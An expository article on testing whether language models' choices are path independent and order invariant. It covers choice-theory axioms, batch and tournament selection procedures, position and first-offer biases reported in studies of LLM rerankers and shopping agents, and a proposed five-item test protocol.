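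Scoring options independently sometimes lowers accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, scoring each option on its own was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the full method. When Rajput and colleagues gave Jev 128 options, separate yes-or-no questions found the correct one 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% for a single choice. But Amit's models were more accurate than ordinary ones on the main test, by 0.3, 3.1 and 1.2 points for three base models. Training may explain the difference. Amit trained the scores against one another, whereas a yes-or-no question tests whether an option is acceptable, and several may be.

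### Rankings of right answers

A model that scores each option independently has coherent preferences in the sense used here, because one ranking explains its choices for a given question. An untrained network with the same design also has coherent preferences in this sense, so passing a path-independence test gives no evidence about what a model with this design has learned.

The models in these studies rank options by how likely they are to be correct. If a user says "check if alarm is set for six am", a good classifier ranks "alarm query" above "alarm set", and it does the reverse for a request to set an alarm. Neither ranking means that the model favours one kind of request. A tester could give the same architectures questions without a right answer, such as which paint colour is best for a child's room. Scoring each colour independently would guarantee a consistent ranking for that exact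 question, but the ranking could change if the question were reworded.

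## Splitting one selection into several steps

A model that scores each option independently can work through a large menu in pieces and reach the answer it would give to the whole. Ordinary language models offer no such guarantee. Developers often split large selections for them anyway, because models compare a few options more reliably than hundreds. They mostly use one of three procedures:

- In a batch selection, the model picks a winner from each of several groups, then chooses among the winners. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) describes a version that draws the groups at random.
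- In a knockout, options meet in pairs and the winners advance. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, use one to pick the best of eight answers that a model has written to the same question.
- In a running comparison, the current winner meets the next option until none remain. A shopping agent that receives offers one at a time can work this way.

### When a split is a fair test

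Plott's formulas cover all three procedures. Batches follow C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ C(Y)), a knockout applies the same formula in every round, and a running comparison follows C(X ∪ {y}) = C({C(X), y}). A path-independent model therefore ends with the same option under each procedure. If the results differ, the model isn't path independent, provided that every round poses the same problem as the direct choice, a condition that can fail in several ways.

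Some options may never enter a round. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* draws each batch at random from the full set. If a developer draws nine batches of 10 from 100 options this way, the best option has a 39% chance of appearing in none of them, in which case even a perfectly consistent model returns something else.

The meaning of a criterion may change with the menu, even if the wording stays the same. Suppose a model is told to pick the mid-priced wine from nine, priced at $10, $20 and so on up to $90. Choosing from all nine at once, it picks the $50 bottle. If it first chooses within the groups ($10, $20, $90), ($30, $40, $50) and ($60, $70, $80), the winners cost $20, $40 and $70, and its final choice among them is the $40 bottle, even though it followed the instruction correctly in every round.

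The model also has to choose the same number of options at every step. Suppose it ranks a, b, c, d in that order and has to find the best two. If it takes one from {a, b} and one from {c, d}, it ends with a and c. If it takes two in every round, it ends with the correct pair, a and b. *AcuRank* (2025) describes a tournament-style search ranking in which several documents advance from each group. This is harmless for a model with one ranking, but if the model picks a single document in the final round, the procedure combines two choice rules, and Plott's formula applies to only one rule at a time.

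Finally, the model has to make each choice without seeing the earlier rounds, because C(X) depends only on the options in X. If the model responds to order, the options should also keep their relative positions. Otherwise the tester can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of reshuffling.

### Two criteria in a fixed order

A chooser can meet all these conditions and still fail for an understandable reason. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) studies choosers that apply two criteria in a fixed order. The first removes some options, and the second picks from the rest. In one example, an arbitrator rules out any allocation if another on the menu makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, then picks the fairest of those left.

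Suppose the arbitrator is dividing money between two people and judges fairness by the gap between their shares.

| Allocation | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| b | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| c | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Allocation a rules out b because a gives the first person more and the second person the same. Neither a nor b rules out c or is ruled out by it. On fairness alone, b ranks first, then c, then a.

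The arbitrator therefore takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, which is a cycle. From the full menu it takes c, because a removes b and c is fairer than a. Reordering the allocations changes none of these choices, but splitting them does:

| First choice | Winner then meets | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | c | c |
| b or c | a | a |
| a or c | b | b |

In the second row, b eliminates c on fairness before a is introduced and rules b out. By then c is no longer available, although it would have beaten a.

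Splitting the work by criterion avoids the problem. If one step removes every ruled-out allocation from the full menu and the next compares the remaining ones on fairness, the result is c. The removal can be done in batches, as long as all the remaining allocations are compared on fairness together at the end. Similarly, a developer splitting a hiring task could have one agent screen all the applicants and another rank those who pass, instead of having several agents each screen and rank a batch.

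Manzini and Mariotti prove that two criteria applied in a fixed order can explain a choice function if and only if it satisfies two conditions. The first, Expansion, says that a chooser that takes an option from each of two menus must also take it from their union. The second is a weak form of the axiom of revealed preference. If the chooser takes x from {x, y} and from a larger menu that contains both, it must not take y from any subset of that menu that contains x.

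With three options, 12 of the 24 order-invariant rules meet both conditions. These are the six rankings and the six cyclic rules. The other 12 violate Expansion because one option wins both of its pairs but loses the full menu. A cycle in a model's pairwise choices may therefore come from two sensible criteria, but they can't explain why a model would choose an option over each rival and then reject it from the full menu.

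### The current winner meets the next option

Yildiz's list-rational chooser also makes this kind of comparison, but mentally. It sees the whole menu and compares the options in a fixed private order, keeping only the winner of each comparison. Yildiz motivates the rule by limited memory, since a chooser that can remember only one option can keep its current favourite and replace it when it prefers the next one.

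If x is the last option of S in the private order, the rule is

C(S) = C({C(S without x), x}).

This is path independence for one split of each menu, the one that holds back the last option. Other splits can give different results. A developer who happened to present the options one by one in the chooser's private order would find no path dependence, even if the chooser's preferences formed a cycle.

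Yildiz's test for list-rational choice doesn't require the tester to know the order. If y comes after x, the chooser takes x from a menu containing both if and only if it takes x from that menu with y removed and also takes x from {x, y}. If a menu breaks this rule, x must come after y. The choices are list-rational if and only if these inferred orderings contain no cycle.

With three options, list-rational choice allows the same 12 rules as applying two criteria in a fixed order, so a tester can't tell the procedures apart. With more options, each procedure can produce choices that the other can't.

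A running comparison favours options that enter late if the pairwise choices are partly random. Suppose every comparison among eight options is a coin flip. The last option wins half the time, while the first has to win seven comparisons in a row and has a 1 in 128 chance. In a knockout, each option needs three wins and has a 1 in 8 chance.

Search engines that use language models to reorder results face this asymmetry. *RankLLM* (2025) describes a common method in which a window slides up the list of results from the bottom, and the model reorders the documents inside the window at each step. With a window of two documents that moves one place at a time, the winner of each comparison is compared with the next document up. The document that the original search put first enters last, so it needs only one win to finish first. This is reasonable if the original search was good, but the final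 choice then partly reflects the earlier ranking.

*LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) finds the most relevant document in a single pass of pairwise comparisons. The single pass took 0.37 seconds, compared with 1.97 seconds to find the top five, and did equally well at putting a relevant document first. But comparing pairs doesn't remove order effects. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) rates sensitivity to input order as low when a model scores documents one at a time, medium when it compares pairs, and high when it reads a whole list.

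### Batches against a single prompt

*Overwhelmed by Choice* compared choosing in a single prompt with choosing in batches, on questions that had one correct option. With 160 options, Llama 3.1 8B was about 20 percentage points more accurate when it chose in batches, both at finding a relevant passage and at medical diagnosis. A gap that size means the two procedures gave different answers to at least about a fifth of the questions. Stronger models also have trouble with long menus. In a single prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy on diagnoses fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

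The study's checks suggest that longer prompts explain only a small part of the decline. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered Llama's accuracy on diagnoses by 6.5 points on average and slightly raised it on passages. This control is incomplete, because a prompt with 160 options ran to about 14,000 tokens for passages and 19,000 for diagnoses. In another check, lengthening the wrong options added about 7,000 tokens to the largest menus but didn't consistently reproduce the decline.

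An option's position in the list matters more. With 160 diagnoses, 81% of Llama's answers came from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The researchers also identified each question's strongest wrong option, then inserted the correct answer at different positions. The later the correct answer appeared, the less often it replaced the wrong option as the model's answer. So even within a single prompt, an early favourite can act as a current winner that is hard for later options to beat.

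Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, came closer to testing path independence. They asked five open-weight models which material to test next to find the one with the best value of some property, such as the strength of a steel. After each choice, the model learned the measured value and chose again. It either saw all the untested materials in a single list or chose from random batches of up to 20 and then from the batch winners. The instruction and the record of past results were the same in every call, the temperature was zero, and reasoning was off.

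The table shows how many tests two of the models needed, on average, to find the best material.

| Property (number of materials) | Gemma 4 31B, one list | Gemma 4 31B, batches | DeepSeek V4 Flash, one list | DeepSeek V4 Flash, batches | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr rotation (921) | 31.3 | 13.1 | 110.6 | 16.9 | 462.5 |
| Coercivity (921) | 209.9 | 389.6 | 236.3 | 241.8 | 448.1 |
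| Steel strength (312) | 44.2 | 78.1 | 87.6 | 32.9 | 159.3 |
| Electrostrain (81) | 14.4 | 14.8 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 39.9 |

Both conditions used the same 25 starting points. An order-invariant and path-independent model would have picked the same material at every step in both, so its two averages would have been identical. The large differences show that neither model met both requirements, but not how often a split changed an individual choice, because one different choice also changes the results the model sees later.

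Some of the effect comes from order. Demir and colleagues shuffled the materials, yet DeepSeek chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 positions when it saw all the steels in one list. Batches gave the later steels a chance to be chosen, which may explain why DeepSeek's search became faster. But Gemma's search for strong steels became slower with batches, so splitting does more than remove a position bias. For most models, larger batches helped with steels but hurt with Kerr rotation.

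### Knockouts with model judges

Guan and Du's knockout decides each match between two answers by a vote of several model judges. Each judge compares the answers on one aspect, such as logic or knowledge of the subject, and sees them in both orders. If its preference changes with the order, the procedure picks one of the two answers at random.

Asking in both orders removes much of the position bias within a match, but the result can still depend on which options are matched against each other. Even if every judge had a strict ranking, their majority votes could form a cycle. Path dependence would then come from combining the judges, and testing each judge separately wouldn't reveal it.

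Guan and Du acknowledge that a strong answer can be eliminated early by a difficult match, but report that this rarely matters in practice. Their method beat the alternatives they tried in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. A correct answer may beat most wrong ones, which would make the pairings matter less than they do for choices of taste.

Pairings mattered more in *ArenaRL* (2026), which ranks an agent's attempts at a task. Double elimination with random pairings ranked the attempts less faithfully than single elimination with pairings based on an initial ranking. This happened even though double elimination removes an attempt only after two defeats, which should make it robust to an unlucky match.

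Comparing every pair removes the influence of the pairings, but eight answers then require 28 matches instead of 7. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) takes this approach to rank 20 models, after finding that cycles in a judge's verdicts were strongly correlated with its sensitivity to position.

### First offers and earlier answers

In the studies above, the developer controls the rounds, but an agent in a market also decides when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants and building contractors. A shopping agent searches for businesses, writes to them, receives offers and pays for one.

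One test for position bias in search results used three identical businesses and varied only their places in the list. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each place about equally often. The small model Qwen3 4B chose the business listed third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

The order in which offers arrived had a far stronger effect than their position in a list. Every model took the first offer in 60–100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it in some conditions, while GPT-4.1, at its least biased, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A model can therefore show almost no bias by list position and still depend heavily on the order in which offers arrive.

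Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents were satisficing, since they often paid before comparing any alternatives. Such an agent never chooses from the full menu, so its purchase doesn't show which offer it would take if it saw all three. Making it wait for all three offers would distinguish a habit of stopping early from a preference for the first offer.

Stopping early can leave customers worse off when the offers differ. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the customers' total benefit, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more results wrote to more unsuitable businesses, then accepted poor offers that arrived early. This is still a hypothesis, because most of the models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw.

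An agent that keeps comparing options may still favour its earlier choice because that choice is visible. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two answers, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and then gave a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The second prompt either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

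Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Blank advice gives the cleanest comparison because it adds no information. With blank advice, the model never changed a visible answer. Judging by the published averages, it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, because of random sampling and small differences between the prompts. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

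Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because the answer is its own. Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. In an easier task about even numbers, the researchers displayed a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. When they attributed the first answer on latitudes to another model, the effect disappeared, and the answer changed 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

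These experiments repeated the same question, whereas a running comparison adds a new option each time. If the effect carries over, the model will favor the current winner whenever the conversation shows that the model chose it. This can make the final choice depend on the order of the options, as with Rubinstein and Salant's chooser, who replaces an item only for a large enough improvement. Presenting the current winner as just another option, without saying who chose it, might remove the effect.

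### Separating the causes

A difference between a direct choice and a split one can have several causes, which call for different checks.

| Cause | How it changes the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Visible earlier choices | The model favours an option because it chose it before | Hide the earlier rounds, or attribute the choice to another model |
| Information from rejected options | Options seen earlier affect how the model judges the rest | State the same facts in every round |
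| Context length | The model compares options less accurately in a long prompt | Add irrelevant text to the short prompts |
| A changed task | The criterion depends on the menu, or the number to choose changes | Use a fixed standard and number |
| Real inconsistency | The model's choices from separate menus fit no single ranking | Repeat the split with the other causes controlled |

If each round runs in a new conversation, the context contains neither the model's earlier choices nor the other text that builds up over several rounds. The model's answer to a menu then can't depend on which round the menu appears in, so a tester can ask about each menu once and work out the result of any split from the stored answers. At temperatures above zero, the tester stores the most probable answer.

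Even with fresh contexts, the final round has fewer options than the full list, so its prompt is shorter and may contain less information. A model choosing a flat can learn from the options listed, as the restaurant diner learns from the menu. It can learn what flats in the city usually cost from a list of fifty, but very little from a final round of two. The tester can make up for this by stating the usual rents in every prompt, much as Demir and colleagues included all past results in every call.

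If the result still depends on the split after these checks, the model's choices from different menus are inconsistent with each other. This can happen when two clear criteria conflict, as in the arbitrator's case, so the finding rules out a single ranking but does not show that the model chooses arbitrarily.

An agent usually carries its history as it works, so a fresh-context test can miss path dependence that matters to its users. A model could choose consistently when it sees each menu separately, yet buy from whichever seller replies first when it acts as an agent. A test of whether sellers can exploit the agent has to include its memory and let it decide when to stop.

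Memory can also reduce path dependence. An arbitrator who remembers the rejected allocation c can bring it back when a rules out b, and so reach c on every path. An agent can do the same by keeping notes on everything it has seen and choosing again from the complete list at the end. But then the agent has to choose from the same long menu that the developer had split up.

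## Turning the theorem into a test for a language model

A tester can check path independence without knowing which option is best, because the check only compares the model's answers with one another. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a general method of this kind based on representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it. The tester generates choice problems, collects the model's answers and checks them against the axioms, without labelled data or human feedback. If the answers satisfy all the axioms, no further test of the same answers can show that the model is irrational in the theorem's sense.

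### Betting odds, budgets and uncertain payoffs

Andrews works through three theorems. The first, by Bruno de Finetti, concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and a dry day a 60% chance. It should then pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it stays dry. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that stated probabilities avoid every such guaranteed loss if and only if they follow the rules of probability. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit someone betting against the model can guarantee per dollar of stakes. Here that profit is 20 cents on two $1 tickets, or 10 cents per dollar.

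Afriat's theorem concerns choices within a budget. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys 4 apples and 2 loaves when apples cost $2 and loaves $1, but 2 apples and 4 loaves when the prices are swapped. Both times the other basket would have cost only $8, so the choices imply that each basket is better than the other. Afriat proved that choices fit a utility function if and only if they contain no contradiction of this kind, including longer chains. The usual measure of consistency is the largest share of the budget at which the contradictions disappear, which is 0.8 for this shopper and 1 for a consistent one. According to Andrews, an earlier study found averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 but used only two goods and few budgets.

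The third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers choice under uncertainty. The model divides a budget between claims that each pay out in one state of the world, such as rain or no rain. The theorem gives the exact condition under which one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money explain all its purchases. For example, if the model buys more rain claims and fewer dry claims in one round than in another, rain claims can't have been more expensive relative to dry claims in that round. Andrews found no test of this condition on language models.

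Andrews stresses that a coherent model's beliefs and utility function could still be terrible. The tester also has to choose suitable axioms. Expected utility theory, for instance, rules out a dislike of unknown risks, which some people may want an AI system to have.

He also recommends fixing the model's role within each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model should give consistent answers across roles. The role affects whose preferences the test measures. Tak and colleagues told models to maximise money when testing continuity and independence, but did not always give them a goal when testing completeness and transitivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject. It treats the results as diagnostics of a trained system rather than evidence of a stable utility function.

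### What a pass on some menus proves

The ordinal concavity theorem is also an "if and only if" result, so Andrews's method extends naturally to path independence, although he does not discuss it. No published study appears to have applied the theorem to a language model. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) comes close in design. It gives models the same survey questions with different, overlapping sets of answers, but it tests budget-based axioms. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues fit the cost function that best explains a model's medical decisions, then judge how consistently the model's decisions follow it.

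The main obstacle is that the ordinal concavity theorem assumes a choice from every menu, and twenty items make more than a million menus. Afriat's theorem, by contrast, works with any finite set of budgets. A violation in partial data still counts as a failure, as Yokote and colleagues note, but a pass is harder to interpret.

Suppose a model chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, and nobody asks it to choose from {a, b, c}. These answers contain no violation, because path independence compares a menu with its parts, and we have only the parts. But no path-independent rule could produce them. If such a rule chose an option from {a, b, c}, it would also have to choose that option from both pairs containing it, and the model rejects each option in one pair. If the rule chose nothing from {a, b, c}, it would have to choose nothing from the pairs either.

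For this reason, de Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, count partial data as consistent with a theory only if some complete rule that the theory allows gives the same answers. A pass proves that such a rule exists, but not that the model follows it on untested menus. For example, a model's choices from all ten pairs of five options may fit a ranking, yet it may still choose the lowest-ranked option from the full menu. Random answers to the ten pairs fit a ranking 12% of the time. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, make the same point about budget data and conclude that a pass is informative only if the data are rich enough to rule out departures that matter.

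### A test for partial data

When the model takes one option at a time, the tester can build a ranking from the top down. At each step, the tester places an option that has never lost to another unplaced option. If there is no such option, no ranking fits the model's choices. De Clippel and Rozen prove that the same procedure works for looser requirements, such as "b or c must rank above a", and that it doesn't matter which eligible option the tester places first.

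That extension also makes the procedure suitable for a model that takes one or more items from each menu. By Aizerman and Malishevski's result, a path-independent chooser collects the top items of several rankings. The tester therefore needs a set of rankings whose top items on each observed menu are exactly the items the model took. For every item x taken from a menu S, the tester tries to build a ranking under two restrictions:

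- x comes before everything else in S.
- An item that the model rejected from an observed menu comes after at least one other item on that menu.

If every attempt succeeds, the rankings together reproduce all the observed choices. If any attempt gets stuck, no path-independent rule fits the data.

The firm hired b and c from {a, b, c}, and a and d from {a, b, d}. The ranking c, a, b, d can explain why it hired c. To explain why it hired b from the first menu, the tester has to put b above a and c. But the firm rejected b from the second menu, so a or d has to rank above b. Since a is already below b, it has to be d, and the tester can use the ranking d, b, a, c. The two rankings also explain why the firm hired a and d from the second menu. They are the firm's rankings for its writing and design posts, so the procedure has recovered both from two decisions.

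A tester can also estimate rankings statistically. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes how to learn several utility functions from a finite set of observed choices, assuming the chooser takes every option that is best by at least one of those functions. The fitted functions can then predict choices from new menus. Because the method assumes path independence, it is more useful after the test than in place of it.

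### A protocol for five items

With five items, a tester can cover every menu and avoid missing data. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues did this with people in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), offering them all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. Among the 128 participants who had to choose every time, 57% made choices that fit one ranking. Each participant saw each menu only once, so the experiment did not test order invariance.

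A language model can answer every menu in every order:

| Options on the menu | Menus | Lists | Replies per list | Total replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 5 | 120 | 20 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 1 | 120 | 20 | 2,400 |
| Total | 26 | 320 | | 10,000 |

The replies are sampled at temperature 1. Each pair has only two lists, so it needs more replies per list to reach the 400 or so needed to detect a 55% majority. If the two leading options on a larger menu are close, the tester should collect more replies, up to a limit fixed in advance, and report any remaining near-ties separately. For a model that answers without reasoning, a first version of the test can use one reply per list at temperature 0, which takes only 320 calls.

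The choice among the five options should have no right answer, and every prompt should describe the options fully. The tester also gives the same role, purpose and background facts in every prompt, and tells the model that the menu was drawn at random, so that the menu carries little information. The tester starts a new conversation for each call and assigns the option labels at random.

Some replies won't name an option on the menu. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures this with a completeness index, the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. If a model often refuses to answer for a particular menu, the tester should report that menu separately instead of counting only the remaining answers.

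The tester first checks whether the most common answer to each menu is the same in every order. If it is, that answer is the menu's choice. The tester then removes rejected options one at a time and checks that the choice stays the same, which takes 39 comparisons between menus. If order matters, the tester makes the same check on the lists, keeping the remaining options in order, which takes 960 comparisons. The tester can also use the choices from the 20 two-option lists to predict what a partition-independent model will choose from the other 300 lists.

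### Asking for several items

The version for several items uses the same options, but the prompt says that the model will receive everything it picks. Otherwise, the model might return a shortlist. To separate indifference and indecision from strict preference, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) let people choose several options from a menu, so their answers are shortlists rather than bundles.

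The simplest instruction is to take exactly two items. Only the 16 menus with at least three options then involve a choice. Listing each of them in every possible order gives 300 lists, or 6,000 replies at 20 per list. When the number of items to take is fixed, the substitutes condition is enough for path independence. Once the model's answers are the same in every order, the tester makes 25 comparisons between a menu and the same menu with one option missing. In each comparison, the model must still take every available item that it took from the larger menu.

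If the model may take as many items as it likes, the tester has to check irrelevance of rejected options separately, and must also offer the pairs and the single items. This version can detect complements, such as the left and right shoes, that might be missed if the model had to take a fixed number of items.

### How often random answers pass

The table shows how many of the order-invariant rules of each kind are path independent. If a model chose at random from each menu, with every permitted answer equally likely, these shares would be its chances of passing.

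| Items | Takes one | Takes exactly two | Takes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 of 24 | 3 of 3 | 22 of 189 |
| 4 | 24 of 20,736 | 24 of 486 | 485 of 26,254,935 |
| 5 | 120 of 309,586,821,120 | 480 of 4,591,650,240 | 59,386 of about 3.9 × 10²⁰ |

A model that chooses single options at random has a 1 in 4 chance of passing with three items, 1 in 864 with four, and about 1 in 2.6 billion with five. If the model is told to take exactly two items, any answers pass with three items, while random answers pass about 1 time in 20 with four and 1 in 9.6 million with five.

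The figure of 59,386 comes from OEIS's *Number of different antimatroids on n labeled items*. An antimatroid is a type of family of sets, and *Antimatroids Induced by Matchings* (2017) cites a proof that path-independent rules correspond one to one with antimatroids, so the figure also counts these rules. *Counting combinatorial choice rules* (2007) finds that the share of all rules that satisfy the substitutes condition approaches zero as items are added, but that these rules still far outnumber the rankings of single items.

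If a model passes the test when choosing several items, its choices therefore still have many possible explanations. Of the 480 path-independent rules that choose exactly two of five items, only 60 take the top two items of a single ranking, while the other 420 require at least two different rankings.

A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how close a model came to passing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report the smallest number of choices a tester would have to discard for the rest to fit a ranking. People who had to choose averaged 0.88 out of 26, and simulated random choosers averaged 10.89. The paper also uses a "swaps" index, which finds the best-fitting ranking and counts how many options the person passed over that rank above the ones they chose. This index penalizes taking the worst of five options more than taking the second best.

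When a model fails the test, the tester can check whether a looser theory fits its choices. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *The number of boundedly rational choices on four elements*, counted how many choice rules on four items each of several theories can explain. Of the 20,736 possible rules, applying two criteria in a fixed order explains 264 and list-rational choice explains 240, so a match with either is fairly strong evidence. A theory of limited attention, in which the chooser has one ranking but may overlook some of the menu, explains 7,776 rules, or 37.5%, so a match with it is weak evidence.

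Testing every menu also makes these checks easier. De Clippel and Rozen show that testing whether choices follow two criteria applied in a fixed order is computationally hard on arbitrary partial data. It becomes easy when the data include every pair and every set of three whose pairwise choices form a cycle.

### Trivial rules that pass

Simple rules can pass the test even though random answers rarely do. "Always take the alphabetically first name" is a strict ranking, so it passes every reordering, deletion and split, however many items there are. "Take the shortest description" also passes if no two descriptions have the same length. "Take everything" passes the version that lets the model choose any number of items. A model designed to score each option separately passes regardless of what it has learned.

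Renaming the options exposes a model that chooses alphabetically. Suppose the tester gives five headsets invented names, finds the model's ranking, then randomly reassigns the same names and repeats the test. The alphabetical chooser passes both times, but its ranking of the headsets follows the names, so the two rankings would match only 1 time in 120. With a second random reassignment, all three rankings would match only 1 time in 14,400.

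Renaming doesn't catch a model that always takes the shortest description. To catch it, the tester has to rewrite the descriptions so that a different one is shortest, without changing the facts. More generally, a rewording exposes a rule only if it changes the feature that the rule depends on. A model that always takes the cheapest headset should make the same choice under every faithful rewording, because price is one of the facts that the rewording preserves.

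Andrews says that violations caused by describing the same problem in different words, or in a different word order, "count". By this standard, the alphabetical chooser fails once the tester combines the versions. The tester should still analyse each version separately first, because they can't tell from combined data whether a model ranks names or has cyclic preferences. Someone also has to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing, because the model's choices can't establish this.

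Extra versions need only pairs, which are enough to show that a ranking has changed, so one renamed version and one reworded version add 8,000 replies. Adding these to the one-item and two-item versions brings the total to 24,000, fewer than half as many as Song and colleagues collected to test transitivity.

### Reading the results

The table gives the most likely explanations for each pattern, assuming the tester has collected enough replies to identify the most common answers. "Removing options" means removing rejected options, unless the table says otherwise. If order matters, the remaining options keep their original order.

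| Version | Reordering changes the choice | Removing options changes the choice | Renaming or rewording changes the choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | No | No | No | One ranking based on the content of the options |
| One item | No | No | Yes | One ranking for each wording, based partly on names or phrasing |
| One item | No | Yes, and the pairs form a cycle | Yes or no | Two criteria in a fixed order, a private order of comparison, or a mixture of rankings |
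| One item | No | Yes, but the pairs fit a ranking | Yes or no | Information or reasons that depend on the menu, difficulty with larger menus, or a mixture of rankings |
| One item | Yes | No | Yes or no | A ranking with ties that position breaks, from indifference or satisficing |
| One item | Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Position outweighs small differences, or the model has a habit such as taking the middle option |
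| Several items | No | No, and the model keeps its chosen items when others go | No | An ordinally concave utility over sets, possibly from conflicting rankings |
| Several items | No | No, but the model drops a chosen item when others go | Yes or no | Complements, or another interaction that ordinal concavity excludes |
| Several items | No | Yes | Yes or no | No single utility function over sets, possibly because the menu changes the task |
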